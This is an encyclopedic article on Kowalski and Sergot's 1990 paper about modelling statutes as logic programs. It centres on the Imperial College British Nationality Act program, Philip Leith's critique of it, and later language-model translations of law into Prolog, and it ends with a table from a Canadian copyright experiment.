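# Kowalski and Sergot's "The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving" (1990)

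## The article, its authors and the dispute behind it

*The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* is an article by the computer scientists Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot, published in July 1990 in *Ratio Juris*, a journal of legal theory (volume 3, number 2, pages 201 to 218). It is about statutes rewritten as logical rules that a computer can apply to cases. Kowalski and Sergot call such a set of rules a logical model. They say that a logical model represents one interpretation of a statute and is useful for some legal tasks, and that people still choose the interpretation.

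Kowalski and Sergot say they aim to summarise how logical models support practical computer systems, describe applications, and explain what nobody should expect of such models. They first consider simple systems that hold a single, fixed interpretation, which they think suitable for the routine administration of complex areas of law, among other uses. They then consider more complex systems that hold several interpretations, some of which may conflict. They regard these as necessary for ambiguous and vague provisions, and better suited to testing proposed legislation and advising citizens.

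The article followed several years of argument over one program, which Kowalski, Sergot and four colleagues at Imperial College London had based on the British Nationality Act 1981.

### Statutes, rules and inference

The Imperial College work dealt mainly with statute law, which a legislature enacts, rather than case law, which develops through court decisions. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) point out in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that much of a statute consists of definitions. The Nationality Act, for example, mainly defines who is a British citizen. Section 1(1) gives citizenship to a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country.

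A definition of this kind fits the form "A if B and C", where A is the conclusion and B and C are the conditions. In outline, half of section 1(1) becomes:

> x is a British citizen
> if x was born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force
> and x had a parent who was then a British citizen

The letter x stands for any person. A second rule with the same conclusion covers parents who were settled in the country without being citizens. A fact, such as Peter's birth in the United Kingdom, counts as a rule with a conclusion and no conditions. A set of such rules is a logic program. Prolog, which dates from the early 1970s, is the programming language most closely associated with logic programs.

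A Prolog system applies the rules by reasoning backwards. It starts from the question, finds a rule whose conclusion matches it, and treats each condition of that rule as a new question. It continues until it can settle the remaining conditions from stored facts, by calculation or by asking the user.

Sergot and colleagues print a sample session in which the user wants to know whether Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks for Peter's date of birth (3 May 1983), whether he has died, and whether he was born in the United Kingdom. Peter must also have a parent with the right status, so the program asks for his father's name, William, and then checks William's citizenship. William was born in 1952, before the Act came into force on 1 January 1983, so his citizenship depends on whether, on 31 December 1982, he was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the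 right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. After thirteen questions, the program confirms that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). The user can type "why" to see which rules prompted a question, and "how" to see the rules behind the answer.

The inference engine does this work, and it contains nothing about nationality. The nationality rules are kept separate, so a programmer can amend them when Parliament amends the Act, or replace them with the rules of a pension scheme, without changing the engine. Sergot and colleagues saw a further advantage in this separation. Each rule in a logic program makes sense by itself, whereas the effect of an instruction in a conventional program depends on what earlier instructions have done to the computer's memory. A reader can therefore compare a rule directly with the section it comes from.

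Kowalski and Sergot use "model" in a sense close to an engineer's mathematical model of a bridge, a formal description that leaves out much detail but can be used to calculate how the bridge will behave. In mathematical logic, the word instead means a structure in which a given set of sentences is true. An engineer's model can be accurate enough for one purpose and too crude for another, and the calculations can be correct even when the model is wrong about the bridge. Similarly, when a statute is modelled as a set of rules, the inference engine determines only whether a conclusion follows from those rules, not whether they give the statute's meaning correctly.

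### The Logic Programming Group

Kowalski, an American logician who received his doctorate from Edinburgh in 1970, was one of the founders of logic programming. In *Bob Kowalski* (2020), an interview with the historian Elisabetta Mori, he recalled developing the theory of logic programming in the early 1970s while Alain Colmerauer and his student Philippe Roussel produced Prolog in Marseille. He moved to Imperial College in 1975, and a Logic Programming Group formed around him there. Sergot was one of his doctoral students.

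The group's interest in law began with Sergot. Ronald Stamper had led a project on LEGOL, a computer language for legislation, and in a 1980 report Sergot showed how to reinterpret LEGOL's rules as statements of logic. He also devised what he called a "query-the-user" facility. Ordinary Prolog answers the user's questions, and Sergot's extension lets it also prompt the user for a fact when it needs one. According to Barker, Jones and colleagues, in *The Scientific Contribution of Marek Sergot*, he and Peter Hammond built this facility, together with the explanations, into a program called APES, which their own small company sold. APES supplied the questions and explanations in Peter's case.

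APES was an expert-system shell. An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as rules and uses them to give advice, and a shell is such a program without the knowledge. In the early 1980s, people building expert systems found it very hard to get this knowledge from specialists, who often could not explain how they reached a judgement. Statutes seemed to avoid this problem because their rules were already written down.

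### The British Nationality Act experiment

Sergot and colleagues describe the project as an experiment to test whether the logic of Prolog was suitable for expressing and applying legislation. They chose the Nationality Act partly because its new classes of citizenship were controversial, and they hoped a formal version might help clarify the controversy. More important to them, the Act was relatively self-contained and mostly free of the features that make legal reasoning hard to reproduce. It was also so new in the summer of 1983 that it had no case law. Because these conditions were favourable, success with the Act could show that the method was feasible, but it was weak evidence about older statutes with decades of court decisions.

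Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated the Act into rules during July and August 1983 without expert legal help. She covered the first four of its five parts, plus the definitions they depend on in the fifth part and the schedules. This came to about 50 of the Act's 73 pages. Most of what she left out amends or repeals other Acts, deals with offences and legal proceedings, or concerns decisions left to the Secretary of State's discretion.

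The group ran only some of these rules. At first, just a small part of the translation would fit beside APES in the memory of their microcomputers, and most of the work in October and November 1983 went into saving space. By December a machine with 128 kilobytes of memory could run about 150 rules. These covered the ways of acquiring British citizenship under Part 1, the definitions they need, and some common knowledge, such as the lengths of the months. The group estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules and 512 kilobytes. Suitable machines were on sale by 1986, but by then the group had turned to other legislation and had not transferred the program.

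| | Extent |
|---|---|
| Pages of the Act translated into rules | about 50 of 73 |
| Rules running in December 1983 | about 150, in 128 kilobytes |
| Rules estimated for the complete Act | about 500, in 512 kilobytes |

In January 1984 the group demonstrated the program to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act. The visit led to the suggestion that executable rules might help people draft legislation as well as apply it. Layman Allen, an American legal scholar, had made the same point about symbolic logic in 1957. Sergot and colleagues never intended the program to become a working service, and they tested it on only a limited number of real and imaginary people. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), an entry in a research project's survey of legal technology, classes it as a proof of concept, which seems right.

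The program had a remarkable effect on research for its size. Barker and colleagues call the paper about it "hugely influential" in the study of artificial intelligence and law. They are hardly neutral, since Kowalski is one of them and they were writing for a volume in Sergot's honour, but others have reached a similar view. In 2021 the paper received the first CodeX Prize from Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, as Eliot (2021) reported in *How the British Nationality Act unexpectedly spurred AI and the law*.

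### The dispute, 1986 to 1990

The group published its full account of the project in *Communications of the ACM*, a widely read computing magazine, in May 1986. That December, Philip Leith of Queen's University Belfast attacked it in *The Computer Journal*, in a paper titled *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. Leith accused the Imperial College team of "a muddled view of the legal process" and suggested that their work in other fields might be muddled in the same way.

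In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), Leith recalls starting a doctorate in a computer science department around 1981, convinced by the idea of expert systems in law, and soon losing faith in it. His dissertation covered logic programming in a page or two. The examiners, one of whom was keen on Prolog, told him to treat it properly, and his article grew out of the extra work. By then he had moved to a law school, where his colleagues criticised the view that law is fundamentally a system of rules. *The Computer Journal* published the article but, by his account, felt obliged to distance itself from it. He later heard that it had been accepted only because one reviewer, who was unsympathetic to logic programming, argued strongly for it.

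The argument reached the newspapers the following spring. *The Guardian* published Brian Bloomfield's "Logic and rules of law", about Leith's criticisms, on 28 March 1987, and published Kowalski's "How the logic of the law is put on trial" on 16 April.

Research funding made the dispute sharper. The British government had set up the Alvey Programme, a large fund for computing research, in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had chosen logic programming for its software. Leith puts Alvey's public spending at £200 million and believes this made criticism of funded projects unwelcome. He says research funders "flung money at the Imperial College team". Kowalski, however, told Mori that Alvey at first neglected logic programming and that he had to fight hard for a share of the money. Both men were parties to the dispute and were recalling it more than twenty years later. Their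 accounts are compatible if the support came after Kowalski's fight for it. The paper on the Nationality Act acknowledges the Science and Engineering Research Council and does not mention Alvey.

*Ratio Juris* published Kowalski and Sergot's article in July 1990, a little over three years after the exchange in *The Guardian*. A chapter with the same title appears in *Law, Computer Science, and Artificial Intelligence* (1991), a collection edited by Ajit Narayanan and Mervyn Bennun. At least one later bibliography dates the chapter to 1989, before the journal article, but that date is almost certainly wrong. A library record lists the book as published in 1991, and in his editorial *Law, computers and AI* (1992), Narayanan dates the chapter to the same year. The journal version therefore came first, although Kowalski and Sergot may have written the chapter earlier. Intellect reissued the book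 in 1998, and its other chapters include "Computers in court: The irreplaceable judge".

Kowalski and Sergot's 1990 article can be read as a reply to Leith because of its timing and because they so often disclaim ambitions that critics had attributed to them. However, they name no critic and cite none of Leith's work. Their disclaimers contrast sharply with some of Kowalski's earlier statements. In 1980, he said in a survey of researchers that first-order predicate logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", was the only suitable language for representing information of any kind.

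The project's disclaimers began before 1990. In May 1986, seven months before Leith's attack appeared, Sergot and colleagues had already stressed publicly that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning in general, only to apply written rules to individual cases. They had also granted that other formalisms might do as well as Prolog. The dispute probably affected how much space Kowalski and Sergot gave to these limits in 1990, but the choice of journal may also have played a part, since legal theorists would want to know the limits whether or not they had heard of the quarrel.

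## Writing a statute as logical rules

The method behind the 1990 article is easiest to follow in the group's 1986 account of the Nationality Act, which works through the Act's opening sections one by one and records where the translation went wrong.

### The first rule and its revisions

Sergot and colleagues began with section 1(1)(a) of the British Nationality Act 1981, the half of section 1(1) about parents who are British citizens. Their first rule spells out the dates in five conditions, where "commencement" is the date on which the Act came into force. In slightly different wording, it is:

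> x is a British citizen
> if x was born in the United Kingdom
> and the date of x's birth is d
> and d is not earlier than commencement
> and p is a parent of x
> and p was a British citizen on d

Two further rules supply the common knowledge that a mother is a parent and that a father is a parent.

Suppose Anna was born in Leeds on 10 June 1984 and her mother, Ruth, has been a British citizen since commencement on 1 January 1983. With these facts stored, the program substitutes Anna for x and 10 June 1984 for d, and finds that this date is after commencement. It uses the rule about mothers to establish that Ruth is Anna's parent, and Ruth was a citizen on that date. All five conditions hold, so Anna is a citizen. If she had been born on 31 December 1982, the third condition would have failed and the program would have had to try the rules for people born before commencement.

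The rule gives the right answer for Anna but does not fit the rest of the Act. Its conclusion contains no date, while its last condition is about citizenship on a particular date, so the program could never use the rule to establish that a parent was a citizen. The rules must therefore record when a person acquired citizenship. They must also record under which subsection, because section 1(3) entitles some children born in the United Kingdom to registration as citizens only if they are not already citizens "by virtue of subsection (1) or (2)". Anna would have needed this route if Ruth had been a temporary visitor in 1984 and had become a citizen in 1990.

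The group changed the conclusion to "x acquires British citizenship on date d by section 1.1". They added a rule that a person is a citizen on a given date if he or she acquired citizenship on or before that date, is still alive and has not since ceased to be a citizen. The new conclusion needed a date, but section 1(1) does not state when citizenship begins, so the group assumed that it begins at birth.

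Later parts of the Act required more changes. Section 48 lets a parent who died before the birth count in some circumstances, so the group added a few rules. Under section 50(9), a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. A man can therefore legally become the father after the birth, so the group had to add a date to every condition that mentioned a parent. Once there were hundreds of rules, they found that the difficulty of a change was "largely a matter of luck", depending on how they had happened to word the earlier rules.

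Sergot and colleagues admit that trial and error would be bad practice in ordinary programming, where a programmer should derive the program from a correct specification. They argue that translating a statute is more like writing the specification. The rules of a logical model are its axioms, and there is no way to justify axioms as rigorously as the theorems proved from them. This is a good reason to expect trial and error, but the group's way of working added to it. They started with the main definitions and put off complications until they met them. Reading the whole Act first would probably have saved some of the revision.

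Parliament has also continued to amend the Act. Section 1, *Acquisition by birth or adoption*, now extends to births in certain overseas territories and to children of members of the armed forces. The 1986 rules would need new conditions to cover these cases.

### Exceptions

Statutes often state a general rule and put the exceptions elsewhere. Section 11(1) of the British Nationality Act 1981 gave British citizenship to citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies who had the right of abode when the Act took effect. Section 11(2) excluded certain people who had gained their earlier citizenship by registering as stateless persons, unless they met one of two further conditions.

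The group gave the exception its own rule, which concludes that section 11(2) prevents x from acquiring citizenship. They then added to the main rule the condition that section 11(2) does not prevent x from acquiring it. The program tests this condition by negation as failure. It tries to show that the exception applies, and if every attempt fails, it treats the exception as not applying.

This is safe only under the closed world assumption that anything the program cannot establish is false. The assumption is reasonable for section 11(2), which lists the people it excludes. But it would be unsafe to conclude that someone is not a British citizen at all if the rules left out a route to citizenship in another law, and Sergot and colleagues note that lawyers find it notoriously hard to identify every relevant provision. Ordinary negation avoids the assumption because it requires positive proof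 that a statement is false, but the programs that could reason with it were much less efficient than Prolog.

Keeping the exception separate also preserves the layout of the statute. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, illustrate why this matters with a British pension for people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. In August 1978, an expert might have summarised the law as "men over 95 and women over 90". A program with that rule would have been wrong within a year, because the qualifying dates of birth are fixed and so the minimum age rises each year. Rules that follow the text avoid this mistake because they test a person's age on the 1948 date.

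Thomas Gordon objected that rules containing section numbers describe the statute rather than the law. Routen and Bench-Capon answer that statutes refer to their own parts, so a translation that drops the references loses some of the content. Section 1(3) of the Nationality Act supports their answer, because applying it requires knowing which subsection made a person a citizen.

They go further than the Imperial College group had and propose a second level of rules about the provisions themselves, such as "section 79(1) is subject to section 89(3)". An ordinary Prolog system needs an additional program to interpret these rules, and Routen and Bench-Capon call the practical difficulties of writing such a program "formidable".

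### The abandoned infant

Negation as failure does not work properly for section 1(2), which deals with a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law treats the baby as born in the country after commencement to a parent who was a citizen or settled there. The group's first rule therefore contained a double negative: it must not be the case that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.

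Take a baby found in Leeds on 5 March 1985 whose parents nobody can identify. If the program reads both negatives as failure, it reasons as follows:

1. It tries to show that the baby has a qualifying parent. It fails, because it has no information about the parents.
2. It therefore accepts that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. The rule gives citizenship only if the program cannot establish this. It has just done so, and the condition fails.
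4. The baby does not acquire citizenship under section 1(2).

The Act is meant to produce the opposite result. Using ordinary negation in both places also fails, because the two negatives cancel out and somebody would have to prove that the baby had a qualifying parent. The correct reading combines the two kinds of negation, so that the inner negative requires positive proof that the parents did not qualify and the outer one is satisfied when there is no such proof.

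Prolog had no ordinary negation, so the group replaced the inner negatives with positive descriptions. "Not born in the United Kingdom" became "born outside the United Kingdom". For the parents, they wrote a rule that a baby lacks a qualifying parent only if the program can identify both the father and the mother and show that neither qualifies. Under this rule, a baby with one unknown parent becomes a citizen immediately.

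When both parents are known, the program still needs a way to show that they were neither citizens nor settled. In principle, the group could have defined every way of failing to be a citizen under the Act, but there were too many. They made the program ask the user instead, and called this "not entirely satisfactory".

The parents might also come forward years later and turn out not to qualify. The program would then have to withdraw its earlier conclusion. Sergot and colleagues thought the drafters had not anticipated this, since the Act does not specifically provide for it, although the words "unless the contrary is shown" set no time limit.

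### Official discretion

Some provisions were easier to translate than they looked. Section 3(2) entitles certain children born abroad to registration if someone applies within twelve months of the birth. Section 3(4) allows the Secretary of State to extend this limit to six years in special circumstances.

The group wrote two rules, one with the twelve-month limit and one with the six-year limit. The second rule also requires that the Secretary of State has decided to allow the longer period. The program does not predict this decision, so the user has to supply it. The rules are enough to work out whether a child is entitled to registration, but they don't help the official who must decide whether the circumstances are special.

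### Counterfactual conditions

The Act contains many conditions about what would have been true if something had been different. The group explained how it handled these in the 1986 article, but the 1990 article does not discuss them.

Their example comes from section 14(1)(e) of the British Nationality Act 1981, part of the definition of a citizen "by descent", who usually cannot pass citizenship automatically to a child born abroad. It covers a woman born abroad who registered as a citizen through marriage, if her husband became a citizen by descent when the Act commenced or "would have done so but for his having died" or renounced his earlier citizenship. Section 14(1)(b)(iv) contains the same words, and the exception in section 11(2) has a similar phrase about a mother's death.

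Conditions of this kind are difficult because they do not specify what else to assume. If the husband had lived, he might have renounced his citizenship a month later. Counterfactuals also cannot be chained together as ordinary rules can, as Routen and Bench-Capon show with an example about James Bond. Perhaps Bond would have been a Communist if he had been born in Russia, and a traitor if he had been a Communist. It does not follow that a Russian-born Bond would have been a traitor, since he would probably have served the KGB loyally.

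Sergot and colleagues argue that the drafters used the phrase as an abbreviation and did not intend any such open-ended inquiry. The phrase saves the drafter from writing out a long list of conditions that differs only slightly from one elsewhere in the Act. This is plausible for section 14(1)(e), where the question is about a legal status with known requirements, not about how the man's life would have gone.

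The group therefore wrote out the conditions as two sets of rules, one for people alive at commencement and one for people who had died before it but had met all the other requirements. The first set would exclude a husband who died in November 1981, because it checks his status immediately before commencement. His case falls under the second, which checks whether he met the other requirements before he died.

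The group found this "extremely tedious". Someone had to analyse the provisions thoroughly to recover the unstated conditions, and the number of rules grew substantially. The drafter had used the phrase to avoid this work. Duplicate rules are also hard to maintain. Routen and Bench-Capon describe a benefit for people on holiday abroad who would qualify for the main benefit if they were in the United Kingdom. A programmer can copy the main rule without the condition about being in the country, but must then remember to change the copy whenever Parliament changes the main benefit.

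Sergot and colleagues mention two alternatives. In the first, a Prolog program temporarily changes its own database, for instance by deleting the fact that the husband died, and restores it after drawing the conclusion. This works, but the rules no longer have a fixed logical meaning, because what follows from them depends on what the program has done to its database. The second keeps the logic intact by using a proof predicate, a condition of the form "C follows from T", where T is a set of rules and facts. The program can then check whether the husband's citizenship follows from a version of T that omits his death. Routen and Bench-Capon propose a similar predicate, called WOULDBE.

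A proof predicate seems particularly useful for section 7(1)(a), which asks whether a person would have been entitled to registration if certain paragraphs of the Immigration Act 1971 had remained in force, because T could include the old paragraphs. However, somebody must still decide which facts to change and which to keep, and Sergot and colleagues thought the main difficulty was discovering what the drafter had intended. In 2012, Barker and colleagues, including Kowalski, wrote that legal logic had still not dealt adequately with counterfactual conditions, a criticism that applied partly to the solution from Kowalski's own group.

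Leith uses the word "counterfactual" differently in his 2010 article, where he accuses the group of misusing counterfactuals. His example is the rule for section 1(1)(a), an ordinary "if" rule that supposes nothing contrary to fact. His complaint is about whether "if" means the same in logic as in a statute, and it does not bear on the "would have" conditions.

### Who should check the rules

None of these techniques guarantees that a rule has the right meaning. Kowalski and Sergot acknowledge in 1990 that their model of the Nationality Act represents a layman's reading. The group had reported in 1986 that they found less ambiguity than they expected and could usually identify the intended meaning without much difficulty. Their lack of difficulty is weak evidence that they read the Act correctly, because a reader without legal training may not notice that a phrase has a second meaning.

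A lawyer could help to write the rules from the start or could correct a draft that someone else has written. Either way, the lawyer has to be able to read them. Kowalski's present version of the method, Logical English, is meant to make this easier. As Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo (2021), in *Logical English for Legal Applications*, describe it, it is a restricted form of English that a computer translates into a logic program. Their first example is section 1(1) of the Nationality Act. In this style, half of the rule would read roughly:

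> a person acquires British citizenship on a date
> if the person is born in the UK on the date
> and the date is after commencement
> and an other person is a parent of the person
> and the other person is a British citizen on the date

A writer of Logical English first declares a template for each kind of statement, such as "*a person* is a parent of *a person*". In a rule, "a" introduces a person or thing and "the" refers back to it. Pronouns are not used, which removes one source of ambiguity. Kowalski and colleagues admit that readable Logical English is difficult to write and expect it to remain so even with better editing tools. They give worked examples but do not test whether lawyers find more mistakes in rules written this way.

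Language models can now write the first draft of these rules. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes the need for people to translate statutes by hand as a constraint on the whole approach. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's o3 did best when it translated both the tax rules and the facts of a case into logic without examples to copy. Smaller models solved only a handful of cases this way.

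Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, measured how often the drafts are right. They gave GPT-4.1, a model well behind the best now available, 20 traffic rules taken from German court decisions about solid white lines. It translated 12 of them correctly from plain English into Prolog. It got 15 right when told to identify who was doing what and describe the scene on the road before writing the rule. It got 11 right when the researchers first reworded the rules in an imitation of Logical English. With so few rules, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the imitation did not follow Logical English's grammar, so the result is weak evidence about the language itself.

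Researchers have tried several ways of catching the errors. In *DeonticBench* (2026), a collection of legal questions with known answers, a generated program passes only if it runs without errors and gives the right answer, and human experts check a random sample. Passing is useful evidence, but a wrong rule can still give the right answer in the cases tested. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a division of labour that would have suited the Imperial College group. A language model writes a provision of the European Union's data protection law as plain "if" rules and as code for PROLEG, a legal reasoning system based on Prolog. Legal experts then review the plain rules, and PROLEG specialists review the code.

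Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models each translate ten provisions of EU law and compared the complete translations. Another model matched the concepts in the different versions, and a logic solver searched for every combination of facts on which two versions gave different answers. Even versions with very similar structures gave different answers in many cases. On Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the models split evenly over whether the law prohibits an AI system that sorts people by race for law enforcement, a question on which legal commentators also differ.

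Sergot and colleagues had said that a translation deserves more confidence when its rules closely resemble the statute. Vernie and Grabmair's result is a reason for caution, since two versions can look alike and still decide cases differently. Their results depend on the matching of concepts, and they could not measure how accurate that matching was. They also compared only language models, so the results do not show how often lawyers would disagree. However, their method turns selected disagreements into short factual scenarios, and a lawyer can say what the outcome of each should be more easily than they can judge a page of rules. The Imperial College group could not have made this comparison in 1983, because it had only one translation of the Act.

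## Using the model and judging its answers

Kowalski and Sergot expect logical models to help officials, citizens, legislative drafters and expert lawyers. A model with one fixed interpretation suits routine administration, since a department generally wants all its staff to read the rules the same way.

### Uses of a model

In one of Kowalski and Sergot's examples, a program checks an official's decision on a benefit claim. Suppose the official refuses the claim because the claimant has too much in savings. Given the same facts, the program finds an exception under which part of the savings does not count, and concludes that the claimant qualifies. The official can look at the rules behind this conclusion, notice the exception and change the decision. She can also reject the advice, for instance because she knows a tribunal has read the exception more narrowly.

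The Imperial College group had some experience of such rules. Sergot and colleagues list projects on government grants to industry, a large company's pension scheme and part of the Immigration Act 1971. In April 1986 the group started work on Supplementary Benefit, a British payment to people on low incomes. However, an official can only make good use of the freedom to reject advice if she has something to check it against. Bench-Capon and Coenen point out that the people who decided British social security claims did not habitually refer to the legislation, but used other materials ultimately based on it. Such an official might notice that the program's answer differed from her usual materials but be unable to tell which was legally correct.

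Kowalski and Sergot also propose separate systems for officials and citizens, built on one model. An official probably knows what "settled in the United Kingdom" means, while a member of the public may need the program to explain it. Because both systems use the same rules, citizens could find out in advance how the department would treat their claims. They might also want to know whether the department's reading is open to challenge, which is a good reason to agree with Kowalski and Sergot that systems with several interpretations would serve citizens better.

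A shared model is possible only because the rules are separate from the inference engine. This separation also makes a department's interpretation of the law easier to scrutinise, because a claimant's lawyer can read the rules directly. In a conventional program, that interpretation is mixed with instructions for asking questions, storing answers and printing letters, and the lawyer has little hope of finding it. If a logic program's answer looks wrong and the engine works reliably with other sets of rules, the cause is probably a rule or a fact, and the explanation shows which ones the program used. Sergot and colleagues claimed in 1986 that knowledge in this form is "easy for both naive users and experts to understand", but they reported no trial with either group.

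Before a bill becomes law, drafters could run the same stock cases through a model of each new draft and look at any answer that changed. A more ambitious use is to prove a general property of the draft, such as that nobody can qualify for two benefits meant as alternatives. A proof would cover every possible claimant, not just those in the stock cases.

Kowalski and Sergot concede that nobody had yet established the value of such proofs to drafters. The Nationality Act project offered little evidence either way. Sergot and colleagues managed to derive a few general consequences of the Act, but Prolog works best on individual cases and sometimes loops forever even when a proof exists.

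A program can most obviously help an expert lawyer by following long chains of cross-references without skipping a step. Richard Susskind, who wrote *Expert Systems in Law* (1987), had another reason for wanting lawyers as users. Morris explains in *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning* (2020) that Susskind expected a lawyer to notice when a program failed to ask about something relevant, which most citizens would not.

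### Peter in court

Kowalski and Sergot insist that the program's answer is only a consequence of the model, though any of these users may be tempted to treat the answer as the law. Their example is again a man called Peter, who is a British citizen according to the model but loses his case in court.

A court can disagree with the program's answer even if the program has reasoned perfectly. The facts could be wrong, for example if Peter named William as his father and the court finds that it was somebody else. The model could misstate the Act, or leave out another statute or an earlier court decision that affects the case. The court could also have made a mistake, which a higher court might correct. Until it does, Peter will have trouble getting anyone to treat him as a citizen, even if the rules make him one.

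Kowalski and Sergot speak of a model's "accuracy" rather than its "correctness". To a programmer, "correctness" suggests a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and nobody can give such a proof for a translation from English. A model may be accurate enough to sort routine claims but not to decide an appeal.

Judges and officials therefore keep most of the hard decisions. A court still has to find the facts, choose between readings of the Act and decide how far a precedent extends. An official has to exercise any discretion that the law allows. The program works out the outcome from the facts and a chosen reading. In complicated legislation this step can be long and easy to get wrong, so help with it is useful, but parties probably seldom go to court over it.

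Susskind had made a similar distinction in 1987. According to Morris, Susskind argued that an expert system contains an expert's formulation of the law, not the law itself. A user of the Nationality Act program could easily have missed this distinction. In the sample session that Sergot and colleagues print, the answer begins "Yes, I can confirm that Peter is a British citizen". It cites section 1(1) but does not mention that it rests on one reading of the section.

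### Leith's objections

Leith wrote in 1986 that he wished to dispute the power of logic programming, but his main argument was about the nature of law. Ponnu summarises it in *A Critical Review of the Attempts to Represent the Law* (1996). Anyone who bases a program only on "paper rules", the rules as written down, assumes that courts settle cases by applying clear rules mechanically to the facts. Ponnu writes this assumption as R × F = D, meaning that rules combined with facts produce a decision. Leith replies that such clear rules are fictional. He argues that the sources of law support different interpretations and have unstated exceptions, that judges can manipulate them, and that many things other than rules affect the result.

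He also objected to programs about citizenship on political grounds. According to Ponnu, he warned that they could inadvertently formalise the racism in nationality legislation and in how judges interpret it.

In his 2010 article, Leith puts more weight on lawyers' daily work. He calls law "agonistic", meaning that a legal position develops through confrontation with an opposing one. He and John Morison had interviewed barristers, who valued knowing how to move a case through the courts more than knowing the rules of law. One told them that very few cases would end the same way whichever judge heard them. Another did a lot of licensing work, where businesses pay senior barristers large sums to argue over every small point. Leith imagines two people in court, each waving a computer printout that supports their side, and calls the picture ludicrous.

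Leith also argues that the builders of these systems never properly studied what users needed. Mycin, an American program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, worked in the laboratory, but doctors did not use it on the wards. CASE, a program to help magistrates with sentencing, never got beyond demonstrations. Leith doubts that it met a real need, because technical law did not appear to be the difficult part of a magistrate's work. He believes that any supposedly working legal expert system will turn out, on close inspection, to be unused and not much different from a checklist.

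### How far the disclaimers answer him

Kowalski and Sergot's distinction between the model and the law partly answers the objection about clear rules. A model can represent one interpretation of a statute even if the statute has several. The distinction also deals with the two printouts, which would be consequences of two different models. The judge would still have to choose between the interpretations behind them.

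A model with a single interpretation might still be of little use in that courtroom. If lawyers spend most of their effort on facts, procedure and disputed readings, a program that takes the facts and the reading as given helps with only a small part of their work. Kowalski and Sergot more or less accept this when they recommend such models for routine administration and propose systems with several interpretations for harder provisions. But Leith interviewed barristers, who mostly see cases that somebody has chosen to fight. The interviews have little bearing on the many benefit claims that officials settle without any argument about what the rules mean.

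The disclaimers do not answer the objection about users, because a list of possible uses does not show that anybody wants them. Bench-Capon, who had worked with the group, gives Leith some support here. He and Coenen write that the main motive for the Imperial College work was to demonstrate the power of logic programming. Ennals, another former colleague of Kowalski's, wrote in a review of *Expert systems in law* that Leith had misunderstood the enterprise and its objectives but was right that the people building the systems lacked legal knowledge.

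The objection about racism also stands, because an accurate model of a discriminatory statute will give discriminatory answers. A critic could use the model to find out which people a provision excludes, but an official who uses it to process applications only applies the policy more efficiently.

### What the group had claimed before

Kowalski and Sergot state in 1990 that they never claimed to model all legal reasoning. Leith quotes a passage that seems to count against them. In a 1982 chapter, Sergot wrote that once the law is in a suitable form of predicate logic, "that formulation can function as a program which interprets the law".

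This sentence covers "the law" in general, not just statutes or routine cases, but it does not claim that all legal reasoning works this way. "Interprets" is also ambiguous. A lawyer would naturally read more into the word than Sergot may have intended. In computing, an interpreter is a program that carries out instructions written in a programming language, so Sergot may have meant only that a computer could run the rules.

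In their 1986 article, Sergot and colleagues explicitly denied that they were trying to simulate legal reasoning in general. But they also promised that "consequences of the act can be determined mechanically", which blurs the distinction between the law and the model that Kowalski and Sergot later insisted on. Elsewhere in the article they described the program's answers more carefully, as consequences of the rules together with the user's information. The 1990 statement is therefore fair as far as these two texts go, but the group had not always kept to this distinction, and Leith had some excuse for reading them as he did.

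Sergot returned to the quarrel in "Bob Kowalski: A Portrait" (2002), a chapter in a collection of essays honouring Kowalski. According to Leith, the chapter gives the view from inside the group and suggests that he was wrong on most or all points. Leith calls it hagiographic and says that Sergot seems to be "in denial" about his 1982 claims. Leith is an opponent, so Sergot might describe the chapter differently.

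Leith also complains that the portrait leaves out the decline of logic programming. He quotes Kowalski's admission in 2001 that it had failed to replace conventional programming languages and that, if it were as good as its supporters had believed, it would have had Java's position. That admission was about programming in general. Kowalski argues that logic programming, in one form or another, has been the dominant way to represent legal documents in AI and law research since the 1980s. Both statements can be true, but neither is evidence that lawyers or officials used the results.

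### Searching a statute for faults

Morris has since tried the idea of testing legislation on a small scale. For a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Morris translated part of Canadian copyright law into rules and searched them for a fault exposed in *Euro-Excellence v Kraft*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2007. Kraft Canada held an exclusive Canadian licence for the Toblerone logo from its European parent companies, which made the chocolate. When Euro-Excellence bought genuine Toblerone bars in Europe and sold them in Canada, Kraft Canada sued it for copyright infringement.

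Canadian law restricts the import of a copy for sale if its maker would have infringed copyright by making it in Canada. Here the makers owned the copyright, and five of the nine judges thought that an exclusive licensee could not sue the owner for infringement. On this view, the makers would not have infringed copyright by making the bars in Canada, so importing the bars did not infringe it either. For the experiment, Morris assumed that the legislature had not meant to leave an injured licensee without a remedy.

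His program looked for any infringement for which the rights holder could not sue. It generated the cases itself by giving people roles such as owner, manufacturer and seller. One person could have several roles, and the product could be made in Canada or abroad. Three roles can be divided among one, two or three people in five ways, so the two places of manufacture make ten cases. Further searches added a licence, an assignment (an outright transfer of the copyright) or both.

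| Roles | Cases | Running time | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, manufacturer, seller | 10 | under 3 seconds | 0 |
| These three, licensor and licensee | 104 | about 30 seconds | 3 |
| These three, assignor and assignee | 104 | about 30 seconds | 0 |
| All seven | 8,280, by Morris's count | several hours, then abandoned | none reported |

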